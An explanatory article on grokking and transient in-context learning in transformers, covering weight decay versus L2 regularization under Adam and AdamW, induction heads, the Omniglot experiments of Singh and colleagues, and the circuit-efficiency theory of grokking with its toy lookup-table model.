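# Transient in-context learning as the reverse of grokking, and what circuit efficiency explains about it

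## Background: grokking, in-context learning and weight decay

In grokking, a neural network first memorizes its training data, so it answers every training example correctly but does badly on new ones. Much later, sometimes after a thousand times more training, it switches to a rule that also works on new examples. Transient in-context learning runs in the opposite order. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, first learns to answer a query by using examples in its input. With further training, it loses that ability and relies on answers stored in its weights.

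In both grokking and transient in-context learning, the network can fit its training data in two ways, only one of which works on new items, and training moves it from one to the other. The puzzle is why training moves toward the solution that works on new items in grokking but away from it in transient in-context learning. The proposed explanations all rely on some basic facts about how training works.

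### Logits, loss and weight norm

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, symbols, or images in vector form) and gives every possible answer a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer $y$:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

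An optimizer computes the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. It then takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the overall size of the weights.

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct logit is the largest, while the loss also depends on how much larger it is than the others. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) expresses this through the logit margin $m$, the correct logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the others. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. For example, if there are three possible answers and the network gives the correct one a logit of 2 and the others 0, the loss is about 0.24.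 Doubling all the logits leaves the network's answer unchanged but reduces the loss to 0.036, and tripling them reduces it to 0.005.

A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, usually through larger weights. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that once training accuracy reaches 100%, the updates align strongly with the direction that scales up the logits. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that weights keep growing in linear classifiers. If some linear rule separates the classes, no finite set of weights minimizes the loss, and under gradient descent the weight norm grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof does not cover transformers, but larger weights can lower their loss in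 the same way.

### Weight decay and L2 regularization

Weight decay pushes the other way. At every step it multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_t$ for the loss on the current batch of data, $\alpha$ for the learning rate (the step size) and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. L2 regularization reaches for the same end by another route. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so that the gradient itself pulls the weights towards zero. Under plain stochastic gradient descent the two are the same thing. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda'\theta$, the step subtracts $\alpha\lambda'\theta$, and with $\lambda' = \lambda/\alpha$ that comes to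 $\lambda\theta$.

The equivalence fails under Adam, the optimizer family that most transformer experiments use. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. An L2 penalty is part of the gradient, so Adam divides the penalty too. AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, keeps the decay outside the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the two updates in a slightly simplified form:

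$$\text{Adam with L2:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t + \lambda\theta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two weights are the same size but one has typical gradients of 1 and the other 0.01, the L2 penalty pulls the first towards zero about a hundred times more weakly than the second, whereas AdamW pulls both equally.

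Software libraries and papers often use "weight decay" for both methods, which Loshchilov and Hutter point out is misleading. Coefficients are not interchangeable between them, because a coefficient of 0.01 shrinks individual weights differently with L2 regularization under Adam than with AdamW. AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a common setting in grokking experiments, shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve in about 700 steps.

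Weight decay also stops the logits from growing indefinitely. Barron and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 31 and varied $\epsilon$. With weight decay, the margin levelled off near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, about 18.4 at the usual setting of $10^{-8}$, while without it the margin kept growing. After memorization, larger logits still reduce the loss, but weight decay shrinks the weights that produce them. Training therefore favours circuits (internal mechanisms that map inputs to outputs) that produce large logits from small weights, which is the idea behind the efficiency view of grokking.

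### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Adding two numbers modulo 7 means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 7. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. The full addition table has 49 cells. Suppose a network is shown about half of them and has to fill in the rest. It can get the visible cells right by memorizing each one, which doesn't help with the hidden cells, or by learning the rule, which works for both.

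Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small two-layer transformers on tables of this kind, most of them modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so a network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

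The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For one of the harder tables, the composition of permutations of five objects, 25 to 30% of the cells was close to the minimum needed to generalize. In that range, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together, with little delay. On the polynomial $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorized the training data but did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

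Of the training choices that Power and colleagues compared, weight decay helped most. It more than halved the data that a network needed to generalize, relative to most of the alternatives. Decay towards the initial weights instead of towards zero also helped, but less. However, they report in the appendix that the famous million-step run used Adam with no weight decay, a setting they chose to show how late generalization can begin. This counts against any account in which only weight decay can make a network grok.

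To study what happens inside the network during the long flat stretch, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. They found that the network adds by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced points around a circle, adding $a$ and $b$ means turning by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$. A full turn leads back to the start, which has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the final position gives the sum modulo 113.

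In more detail, the circuit works as follows.

1. The embedding, the layer that turns each symbol into a vector, represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network uses only five values of $k$, the "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The middle layers multiply these together and, through the standard trigonometric identities, obtain $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
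3. The output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit made up of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, added over the five frequencies.

Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would be enough to identify that answer, but only by a small margin, because two wrong answers would score about 0.998. The wrong answers that score this high differ from one frequency to another, so adding several cosines widens the gap between the right answer and the rest. Nanda and colleagues call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm because the circuit is built from sine and cosine waves, the components of a Fourier transform.

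There is good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one key frequency from the logits clearly hurt performance, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

Knowing the circuit, they could go back and watch it form. They used two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, and so tests how good the general circuit is by itself. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and looks at the training data, and so tests how much of the work memorization is still doing. Training fell into three phases:

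| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls; the key frequencies are not yet in use |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; the sum of squared weights drops sharply |

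The general circuit is therefore in place well before test accuracy jumps. It grows for thousands of epochs alongside the memorized answers, and the jump comes when the network loses the memorizing weights. Presumably those weights had been adding enough noise to the logits on unseen pairs to obscure the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the last two phases, because the squared weights fall in both. With less decay, their networks took much longer to grok, and with no regularization they did not grok at all. Prieto and colleagues, however, traced such failures to rounding errors in the softmax. After removing those errors, they got grokking without weight decay, while the weight norm rose.

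### In-context and in-weights learning

The two solutions in modular addition are a lookup table and a rule, while in the experiments on transient in-context learning the model can get a label from its weights or from the context. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) set up the task that much of the later work builds on. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character class had a number as its label, which stayed the same throughout training. The transformer saw eight image-label pairs and then a query image, and had to give the query's label.

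A sequence might look like this, with the names standing in for drawings:

rho 17, beth 803, rho 17, ka 44, beth 803, beth 803, yu 1210, rho 17, rho ?

The answer is 17, and the network can get it in two ways. It can find the earlier drawings of rho in the sequence and copy the label that followed them. This is in-context learning, which uses examples in the input and changes no weights. Or the network can ignore the eight pairs and recall from training that rho always goes with 17, which is in-weights learning. Both strategies give the same answer on this sequence, so we can't tell from the training loss alone which one the network is using.

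To find out, Chan and colleagues tested the network on two other kinds of sequence. The test for in-context learning used characters that never appeared in training. Each sequence had four examples of each of two characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the network could not recall the answers from its weights. Guessing between the two labels is right 50% of the time. The test for in-weights learning kept the trained characters and labels but left the query's class out of the context, so the network could not copy the label from there. Guessing on this test is right about once in 1,600 tries.

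*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-studied candidate mechanism for the copying strategy, the induction head, which completes the pattern A B … A with B. The mechanism needs two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the sequence) in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it, so in the example above, every position that holds a 17 also carries the information that rho came just before. At the query rho, the second head, which is the induction head itself, attends to the positions carrying that information and raises the logit of the label there.

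This procedure also works on characters the network has never seen, because it doesn't depend on what A and B are. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in the training of language models, in the same narrow window in which most in-context learning appears. They report strong causal evidence that these heads produce most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence for large models.

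Which strategy a network learns depends heavily on the data. Chan and colleagues varied the share of "bursty" sequences (controlled by rho above), in which the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so that the network cannot succeed by repeating the most common label. More burstiness led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. With 90% of the sequences bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. In-context learning required both burstiness and many classes. Bursty sequences help by putting the answer in the context, and having many classes helps partly because each is repeated less often. But even with equal exposures per class, the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to store the labels in its weights, so fewer repetitions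 don't fully explain the effect.

In most of these experiments, a network had one ability or the other. Some networks trained on skewed data, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, had both. When a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with words in natural languages, the same network learned the ten most common classes in its weights and kept in-context learning for new ones. It never memorized the rare classes. With uniform data, networks did not settle into having both abilities, and Chan and colleagues remarked that some shifted from in-context towards in-weights learning as training went on.

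## How in-context learning fades, and how far this is grokking in reverse

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. With bursty data and many classes, in-context learning had not peaked by then, so it looked like a stable outcome of training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning kept improving, peaked and then disappeared.

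### The experiment

Singh and colleagues kept Chan and colleagues' task of eight image-label pairs and a query, with 1,600 Omniglot characters and 20 drawings of each. Their standard transformer had 12 layers and an embedding size of 64, so it represented each item in the sequence by 64 numbers. A small image network, trained along with the transformer, converted the drawings into this form. The team trained with Adam and used neither weight decay nor an L2 penalty in the baseline runs.

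Every training sequence was bursty, so three of the eight pairs always showed the query's character with its correct label. The result is surprising because the network could answer every sequence by copying and never had to memorize the labels. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some training sequences did not contain the query's character, but a network can't answer those sequences by copying, so it has to learn the labels.

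Singh and colleagues tested which strategy a network was using with versions of Chan and colleagues' two tests and a stricter one they added, the flipped test. The examples below reuse rho and beth, with their trained labels 17 and 803, and the query is always rho.

| Sequence | Pairs in the context | Label to copy from the context | Label stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | rho 17 (three times), beth 803 (three times), two other characters | 17 | 17 |
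| In-context test | rho 0 (four times), beth 1 (four times) | 0 | 17 |
| In-weights test | Eight pairs, none with rho or the label 17 | None | 17 |
| Flipped test | rho 803 (four times), beth 17 (four times) | 803 | 17 |

Only the context can help with the random labels 0 and 1, but the in-context test is lenient because it compares only the logits for those two labels. When 0 is correct, a network passes if it ranks 0 above 1, even if its highest logit is on 17. The flipped test is stricter because the stored label is one of the labels in the context. An answer of 803 means the network followed the context, and 17 means it followed its weights.

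The in-weights test also has a weakness. During training the correct label was always in the context, but in this test it never is, so even a network that has learned every label may do badly on the unfamiliar input. Singh and colleagues checked this by attaching the correct label, 17, to one of the other characters in the context. That pair gives no information about rho, yet accuracy rose earlier than on the ordinary test. Apparently the network was still using the context to narrow down the possible labels.

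### The rise and fall of in-context learning

Singh and colleagues describe the in-context curve by how high it peaks, when it peaks and how steeply it then declines. In the baseline runs, accuracy on the in-context test rose above chance, peaked after the point where the earlier experiments had stopped, and then fell. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly over the same period. The network answered the training sequences perfectly and its training loss kept falling, so someone watching only the training curves would have seen steady improvement.

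Each experiment used just two random seeds, but the two runs gave similar results, and the same rise and fall in in-context learning appeared in many variations of the set-up.

The choice of test affects how early the decline becomes visible. In a shorter set of runs, Singh and colleagues replaced the trainable image network with a frozen one, which speeds up the process. With 12,800 classes, accuracy on the ordinary in-context test didn't decline during the runs, but the same networks' accuracy on the flipped test rose above 50% and then dropped back. Networks with 1,600 classes never reached 50% on the flipped test, so even at their best they gave the label stored in their weights more often than the one in the context. A network can therefore score well on the in-context test even if it usually gives the stored label when the two conflict.

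### What speeds up or delays the loss

In-context learning declined about equally steeply at all depths, and it peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one.

The data made more difference. Singh and colleagues raised the number of drawings per character from 10 to 15 to 20 and got a higher peak, followed by a steeper decline. More classes also raised the peak, but made the decline gentler. To separate these effects, they built two datasets of 256,000 image-label pairs each, one with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings and the other with 1,600 classes of 160. The dataset with more classes gave the higher peak and the slower decline. In-context learning may last longer when the network sees each class less often, and with eight times as many classes it sees each one an eighth as often. The total number of pairs can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both datasets.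 The peak was lower with 160 drawings per class than with 20, so extra variety within a class helps only up to a point.

They also tried making some classes more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the class at rank $x$ appears with probability

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ sets the degree of skew. An exponent of 0 makes all classes equally common. With 1,600 classes and an exponent of 1, the most common class accounts for about 13% of the queries and the top ten for 37%. With an exponent of 2, those shares rise to 61% and 94%.

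An exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak, and the decline after it was shallow. Networks stopped partway through these runs could use both strategies, in line with what Chan and colleagues had found for skewed data. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared, probably because a network that has memorized ten labels can already answer 94% of the queries. Moderate skew has a different effect because it leaves a long tail of rare classes, for which copying remains useful.

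To move a little closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. These embeddings are vectors that represent words and word fragments. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". They made two groupings for each of four LLaMA model sizes, which gave eight datasets. In-context learning did not emerge for one initialization, but wherever it emerged, it later faded.

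In-context learning peaked lower and faded faster on the token data than on Omniglot. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset, which had 16,000 pairs instead of 32,000, but that doesn't fit well with their other results. The token data had twice as many classes and fewer examples of each, and in the Omniglot runs both changes came with a gentler decline. The fixed embeddings seem a more likely cause of the faster fading, because freezing the image network had a similar effect.

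None of these networks was a language model. Natural language has a very large vocabulary and a roughly Zipfian distribution, and Singh and colleagues found that both properties delayed the fading of in-context learning. They suggest this may be why nobody had documented transience in large language models at the time. They were concerned about the practice of training small models on far more data than is optimal for their size, which assumes that abilities persist as long as the loss falls.

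Transience also appears in tasks that look quite different. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of numbers generated by linear rules from a fixed set. When the set had an intermediate number of rules, the networks first approximated ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, and later specialized in the rules from training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience even in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, so transience does not depend on that circuit.

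In-context learning fades only if the network has something to memorize. In the usual set-up of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a theoretical study of in-context classification, every context has newly drawn class vectors, which determine the labels. A full run uses about 410 million different sets of these vectors, far too many for the network to store. To study transience, researchers have to reuse the same associations often enough for the network to memorize them in its weights.

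### The comparison with grokking

Singh and colleagues cautiously suggest that if in-context learning is the more generally useful solution, then its loss is "in a sense" the opposite of grokking. Because regularization can help a network to grok, they predicted that it might also help a network to keep in-context learning. With a suitable L2 penalty, in-context learning did last to the end of their runs.

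The two phenomena compare as follows.

| | Grokking on modular arithmetic | Transient in-context learning (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Which solution comes first | Memorized answers to the training equations | Copying labels from the context |
| Which solution lasts | A rule that covers the whole table | Labels stored in the weights |
| What training loss does | Falls early, then stays nearly flat during the long delay | Keeps falling while in-context learning rises and fades |
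| What the test measures | Accuracy on held-out equations from the same table | Accuracy on characters with new, random labels |
| Weight decay | Usually on, but off in the best-known run | Off |

The order of the solutions is reversed, but the other rows show further differences. The most important is the difference between the tests.

In grokking, the training and test equations follow the same rule, and a network that has only memorized the training equations overfits in the ordinary sense, failing on the test equations. Singh and colleagues' networks never overfit in this way, because practically every training sequence is new to them. A full run of 50 million steps, at 32 sequences per step, uses 1.6 billion sequences, whereas Singh and colleagues estimate that their 1,600 characters allow about $10^{27}$ different ones. The networks' perfect training accuracy is therefore also accuracy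 on unseen sequences, and it stays perfect after in-context learning has gone.

A test modelled on grokking, with held-out sequences from the same generator, would therefore miss the change. The loss of in-context learning shows only when the labels change, which never happens in training. Grokking experiments have no equivalent of this relabelling. If we swapped the names of two answers for a network that had grokked addition modulo 113, it would get those answers wrong, because it has learned one fixed rule and cannot pick up a new one from its input. In the terms used for Omniglot, both solutions in grokking are in-weights learning, whether the weights store individual equations or a procedure.

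The two cases also differ in what counts as the general solution. The rule for modular addition gives the right answer wherever the memorized table does, and in many places where it doesn't. Copying from the context works for new labels, but it doesn't cover everything stored labels do, because it fails when the query's character is missing from the context. Whether the network has lost a more general ability or exchanged one ability for another therefore depends on the inputs it later receives. This is presumably why Singh and colleagues begin their comparison with an "if".

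The amount of repetition also differs. In the best-known grokking run, the training set had 4,656 equations. At Power and colleagues' usual batch size of 512, the network would have gone through them about 100,000 times. The Omniglot sequences practically never recur, but the labels do. In a full run with equally common classes, each character serves as the query about a million times. The network has ample opportunity to memorize in both cases, but what it memorizes in the Omniglot task is true of every sequence the generator can produce.

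### Speed and weight decay

In-context learning fades gradually, while Nanda and colleagues describe the switch in grokking as abrupt. This difference is a weaker objection to the comparison than it might seem, because grokking can also be gradual. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, held-out accuracy took roughly 900,000 steps to climb from near chance to near perfect. The climb looks sudden mainly because they plotted it on a logarithmic time axis. Nanda and colleagues also used their restricted loss to show that the general circuit grows slowly, long before test performance improves.

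Still, grokking and the fading of in-context learning may differ in how sharp the change can be. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the sharp transition in modular arithmetic to a lack of circuits between the memorizing and generalizing ones. The Omniglot task seems to allow intermediate solutions. Runs with skewed data show that a network can store one character's label while still copying another's. It can also use its weights to choose among the labels in the context.

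Weight decay is a more serious problem for the comparison. Typical grokking runs use it and baseline transience runs don't, so they differ in training method as well as task. Either difference could explain why they end in opposite ways.

To separate the two, we need runs with and without a pressure towards small weights on each task. The published experiments supply a rough version:

| | No weight decay or L2 penalty | With weight decay or an L2 penalty |
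|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | Can still end with the general rule, but later and less reliably | Usually ends with the general rule, given enough data |
| Omniglot task | In-context learning fades | In-context learning can last |

The left-hand column shows that weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Without it, the best-known grokking run still ended with the rule for division, while the Omniglot networks ended with stored labels, so the task must affect which solution lasts. The bottom row shows that the training method matters too, because adding an L2 penalty changed the outcome on the same task. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments also differ in their networks, their data and how they shrink the weights. But it does rule out the idea that grokking and transience are one process with weight decay switched on or off.

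### Closer reversals of grokking

Ungrokking reverses grokking on the same test. Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked modular addition and trained them further on a small part of the addition table. Accuracy on the remaining equations fell back to near zero as the networks returned from the rule to memorized answers. This reversal requires removing training data, whereas in Singh and colleagues' runs the data stayed the same throughout.

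A reversal can also happen without any change to the data. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset for ten million steps with no weight decay. Accuracy on new images began its late rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this third phase anti-grokking. In a follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), they report the same three phases in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

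Anti-grokking avoids two of the difficulties with the Omniglot comparison. The test uses new items of the same kind as the training data, and in the MNIST experiment test accuracy rises and falls within a single run, under one training method. The evidence is still limited, because the MNIST network kept a good part of what it had learned. Its accuracy fell to 50%, well above the 10% expected by chance on ten digits, although the follow-up describes the collapse as a return to chance. Prakash and Martin also started that network from weights eight times the usual size.

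Late in training, a few weights in the image network became extremely large, and some of its internal patterns, which had looked like noise before grokking, came to resemble particular digits, such as an 8. Prakash and Martin conclude that the network ends up with a different kind of memorization from the one it began with. They interpret the collapse in the modular-addition transformer as forgetting.

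Weight decay also made a difference in Prakash and Martin's MNIST experiment. When they repeated it with a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy on new images fell slightly after its peak, then stayed near that peak for a long time.

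## The efficiency view: weight decay favours the circuit that needs less weight

An L2 penalty can change which strategy survives on the Omniglot task, so the amount of weight each strategy needs may help determine the outcome. Varma and colleagues explain grokking by how much weight each solution needs. They developed the theory for modular arithmetic, but it requires only a pressure towards small weights and two solutions that fit the training data. The in-context learning experiments can meet both conditions.

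### Two families of circuits

The theory assumes that a network can contain memorizing and generalizing circuits at once, and that both kinds answer the training examples correctly. Only the generalizing circuits also get new examples right. Each kind is a family, because many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm. For example, two networks that add by rotation may use different key frequencies.

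The network's logits are the sum of its circuits' contributions. A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. At a minimum of the total loss, the pressure towards larger logits balances weight decay for each circuit separately. A more efficient circuit gains more logit from the same increase in norm, so it is stronger when the two balance.

Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are enough to produce grokking:

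1. A generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit both do well on the training data, but only the generalizing one does well on the test data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

The network memorizes first because memorizing is faster. The generalizing circuit grows more slowly, but training ends with it because it is more efficient. Moving weight norm to it from the memorizing circuit can lower the total loss. During this shift, the network's answers on the training data stay the same, but its answers on the test data become correct.

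### A toy model with two lookup tables

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model with no neural network in it. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table, which gives a 1 to one answer for each input and a 0 to all the others. The generalizing table $o_G$ has the correct answer for every input. The memorizing table $o_M$ has the correct answer for training inputs and a wrong answer for test inputs. Training can change only how strongly each table counts:

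$$o(x) = w_G\, o_G(x) + w_M\, o_M(x)$$

On a training input, both tables give the same answer, which gets a logit of $w_G + w_M$. On a test input, the correct answer gets $w_G$ and a wrong answer gets $w_M$. Suppose the two weights add up to 10 and there are 113 possible answers. If the generalizing table has 8 of the 10, the model gives the correct test answer a probability of 96%. If it has only 2, that probability is 0.2%. The probability of the correct training answer is 99.5% in both cases, so the training data alone doesn't determine how the weight is divided.

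Weight decay can settle this once the model has a rule for how large a penalty each weight incurs. Varma and colleagues take the rule from a simple type of network with $\kappa$ layers, no bias terms, and activations that replace negative values with zero. Multiplying every parameter of such a network by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$. In a three-layer network, for example, doubling the parameters makes the output eight times as large. Multiplying the output by $w$ therefore requires multiplying the parameters by only $w^{1/\kappa}$.

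Let $P_G$ and $P_M$ be the norms of the two circuits at a weight of 1, so that a smaller $P$ means a more efficient circuit. At other weights the norms are $w_G^{1/\kappa}P_G$ and $w_M^{1/\kappa}P_M$, and the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{train}}(w_G + w_M) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\left(w_G^{1/\kappa}P_G\right)^2 + \left(w_M^{1/\kappa}P_M\right)^2\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay.

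Take $\kappa = 1$, $P_G = 1$ and $P_M = 2$, so that memorizing needs twice the norm for the same logit. With the total logit fixed at 10, the training loss is fixed too, and the best division is the one that minimizes $w_G^2 + 4w_M^2$. Giving everything to the memorizing circuit costs 400, an even split costs 125, and giving everything to the generalizing circuit costs 100. The minimum lies slightly short of that last option. Substituting $w_M = 10 - w_G$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

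$$2w_G - 8(10 - w_G) = 0, \qquad w_G = 8,\quad w_M = 2$$

at a cost of 80. The generalizing circuit gets four times the weight of the memorizing one, but it doesn't get all of it. The cost rises with the square of each weight, so the first units of memorizing weight are cheap. Moving 2 units to the memorizing circuit adds 16 to the cost there and saves 36 on the generalizing side.

Varma and colleagues prove the general result for any number of circuits that give identical logits on the training data. For ordinary weight decay and $\kappa$ below 2, the best weights satisfy

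$$w_i \propto P_i^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ the exponent is $-2$, so halving $P$ quadruples the weight, as in the example. At $\kappa = 2$ the penalty on a circuit is proportional to its weight, so there is no reason to use the circuit with the larger penalty per unit of weight. Above 2, each further unit of weight adds less penalty than the one before, which favours putting all the weight in one circuit even more strongly.

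| $\kappa$ | Cost of weight $w$ | Generalizing to memorizing weight when $P_M = 2P_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w^2P^2$ | 4 to 1 |
| 1.2 | $w^{1.67}P^2$ | 8 to 1 |
| 1.5 | $w^{1.33}P^2$ | 64 to 1 |
| 2 or more | $wP^2$ at $\kappa = 2$, then slower growth in $w$ | All to the generalizing circuit |

The theorem gives the end point of training but not how long it takes to get there. To control the speed, Varma and colleagues made each weight the product of two numbers and trained both. Each number's gradient is proportional to the other number, so a small starting value slows learning. One number started at 0 for both circuits. The other started at 1 for the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 for the generalizing one, so the first training step raises $w_M$ 40,000 times as much as $w_G$.

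They ran this simulation with $\kappa = 1.2$. When all three conditions held, the generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then replaced most of the memorizing circuit, and the test loss and total norm both fell. When they raised $P_G$ to 4, making the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When both circuits had the same starting values, the test loss fell together with the training loss, without a delay.

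Real networks can also generalize without the delay. In modular-arithmetic experiments, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares how long a network takes to generalize with how long it takes to memorize random data of the same complexity. Networks that generalize faster than they memorize show no grokking, even though some of them have enough capacity to memorize the whole training set.

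The toy model shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but Varma and colleagues ask readers not to treat it as a quantitative prediction. It represents circuits as fixed tables, which circuits in a real network are not. Real circuits may also share weights, in which case the weight they need together isn't simply the sum of what each needs alone. The theorem also treats weight decay as a penalty in the loss, whereas their experiments used AdamW, which applies the decay separately.

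### Why more data makes memorizing more expensive

The weight norms $P_G$ and $P_M$ are inputs to the simulation. To explain why the generalizing circuit should need less weight, Varma and colleagues consider what happens when the training set grows by one example.

The solution for the larger dataset can't, on average, be more efficient than the solution for the smaller one. If it were, it would have been the better solution for the smaller dataset too, since it also fits those examples. When an example is added, efficiency falls only if the existing circuit gets it wrong, because the network then has to add weight to correct the answer. A generalizing circuit always gets new examples right, while a memorizing circuit almost always gets them wrong, so $P_G$ stays constant as the dataset grows and $P_M$ rises.

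With only a handful of training examples, memorizing them is presumably cheaper than building a circuit for rotation. If $P_M$ starts below $P_G$ and keeps rising, the two must meet at some dataset size $D_{\text{crit}}$:

$$P_M(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_G$$

Well above the critical dataset size, the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one and the network should grok, while well below it the network should keep its memorized answers.

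A simple assumption shows how the balance shifts. Suppose that every memorized example adds the same amount $s$ to the squared norm, so that $P_M^2 = sD$. The critical size is then $P_G^2/s$, and with $\kappa = 1$ the theorem gives

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \frac{P_M^2}{P_G^2} = \frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}$$

The generalizing circuit gets three quarters of the weight at three times the critical size and one quarter at a third of the critical size. The weight needed to memorize doesn't have to grow in exactly this way, since any steady increase has a similar effect.

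The two circuits may also never need equal weight, because a small table can run out of examples first. Varma and colleagues mention this possibility without giving a case. It might be why Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, even with 95% of the table, although a general rule that is too hard to learn would give the same result.

The decay strength, $\alpha$, appears in neither formula. Stronger decay shrinks every circuit but doesn't change which one needs less weight. The theory therefore predicts that the critical dataset size is the same at every decay strength, as long as there is some decay. Decay strength can still affect how long the switch takes.

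### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113. They used AdamW and computed every update from the whole training set, so one epoch was one step.

Measuring each circuit's efficiency requires networks that contain only that kind of circuit. For pure memorization, "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" replaced the answers with random labels, which leave no rule to learn. For pure generalization, it trained networks on large parts of the table and kept those in which over 95% of the logits' norm came from the sine and cosine terms of the rotation method. Varying the decay strength, dataset size and random seed gave many combinations of logit size and parameter norm.

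The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit when they had more examples to store. In the generalizing networks, the norm for a given logit did not depend on the dataset size. Both results agree with the prediction, though they varied a lot between seeds. Varma and colleagues suspect this is because some key frequencies are more efficient than others. The most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than the generalizing ones, which the theory requires for a crossing to occur.

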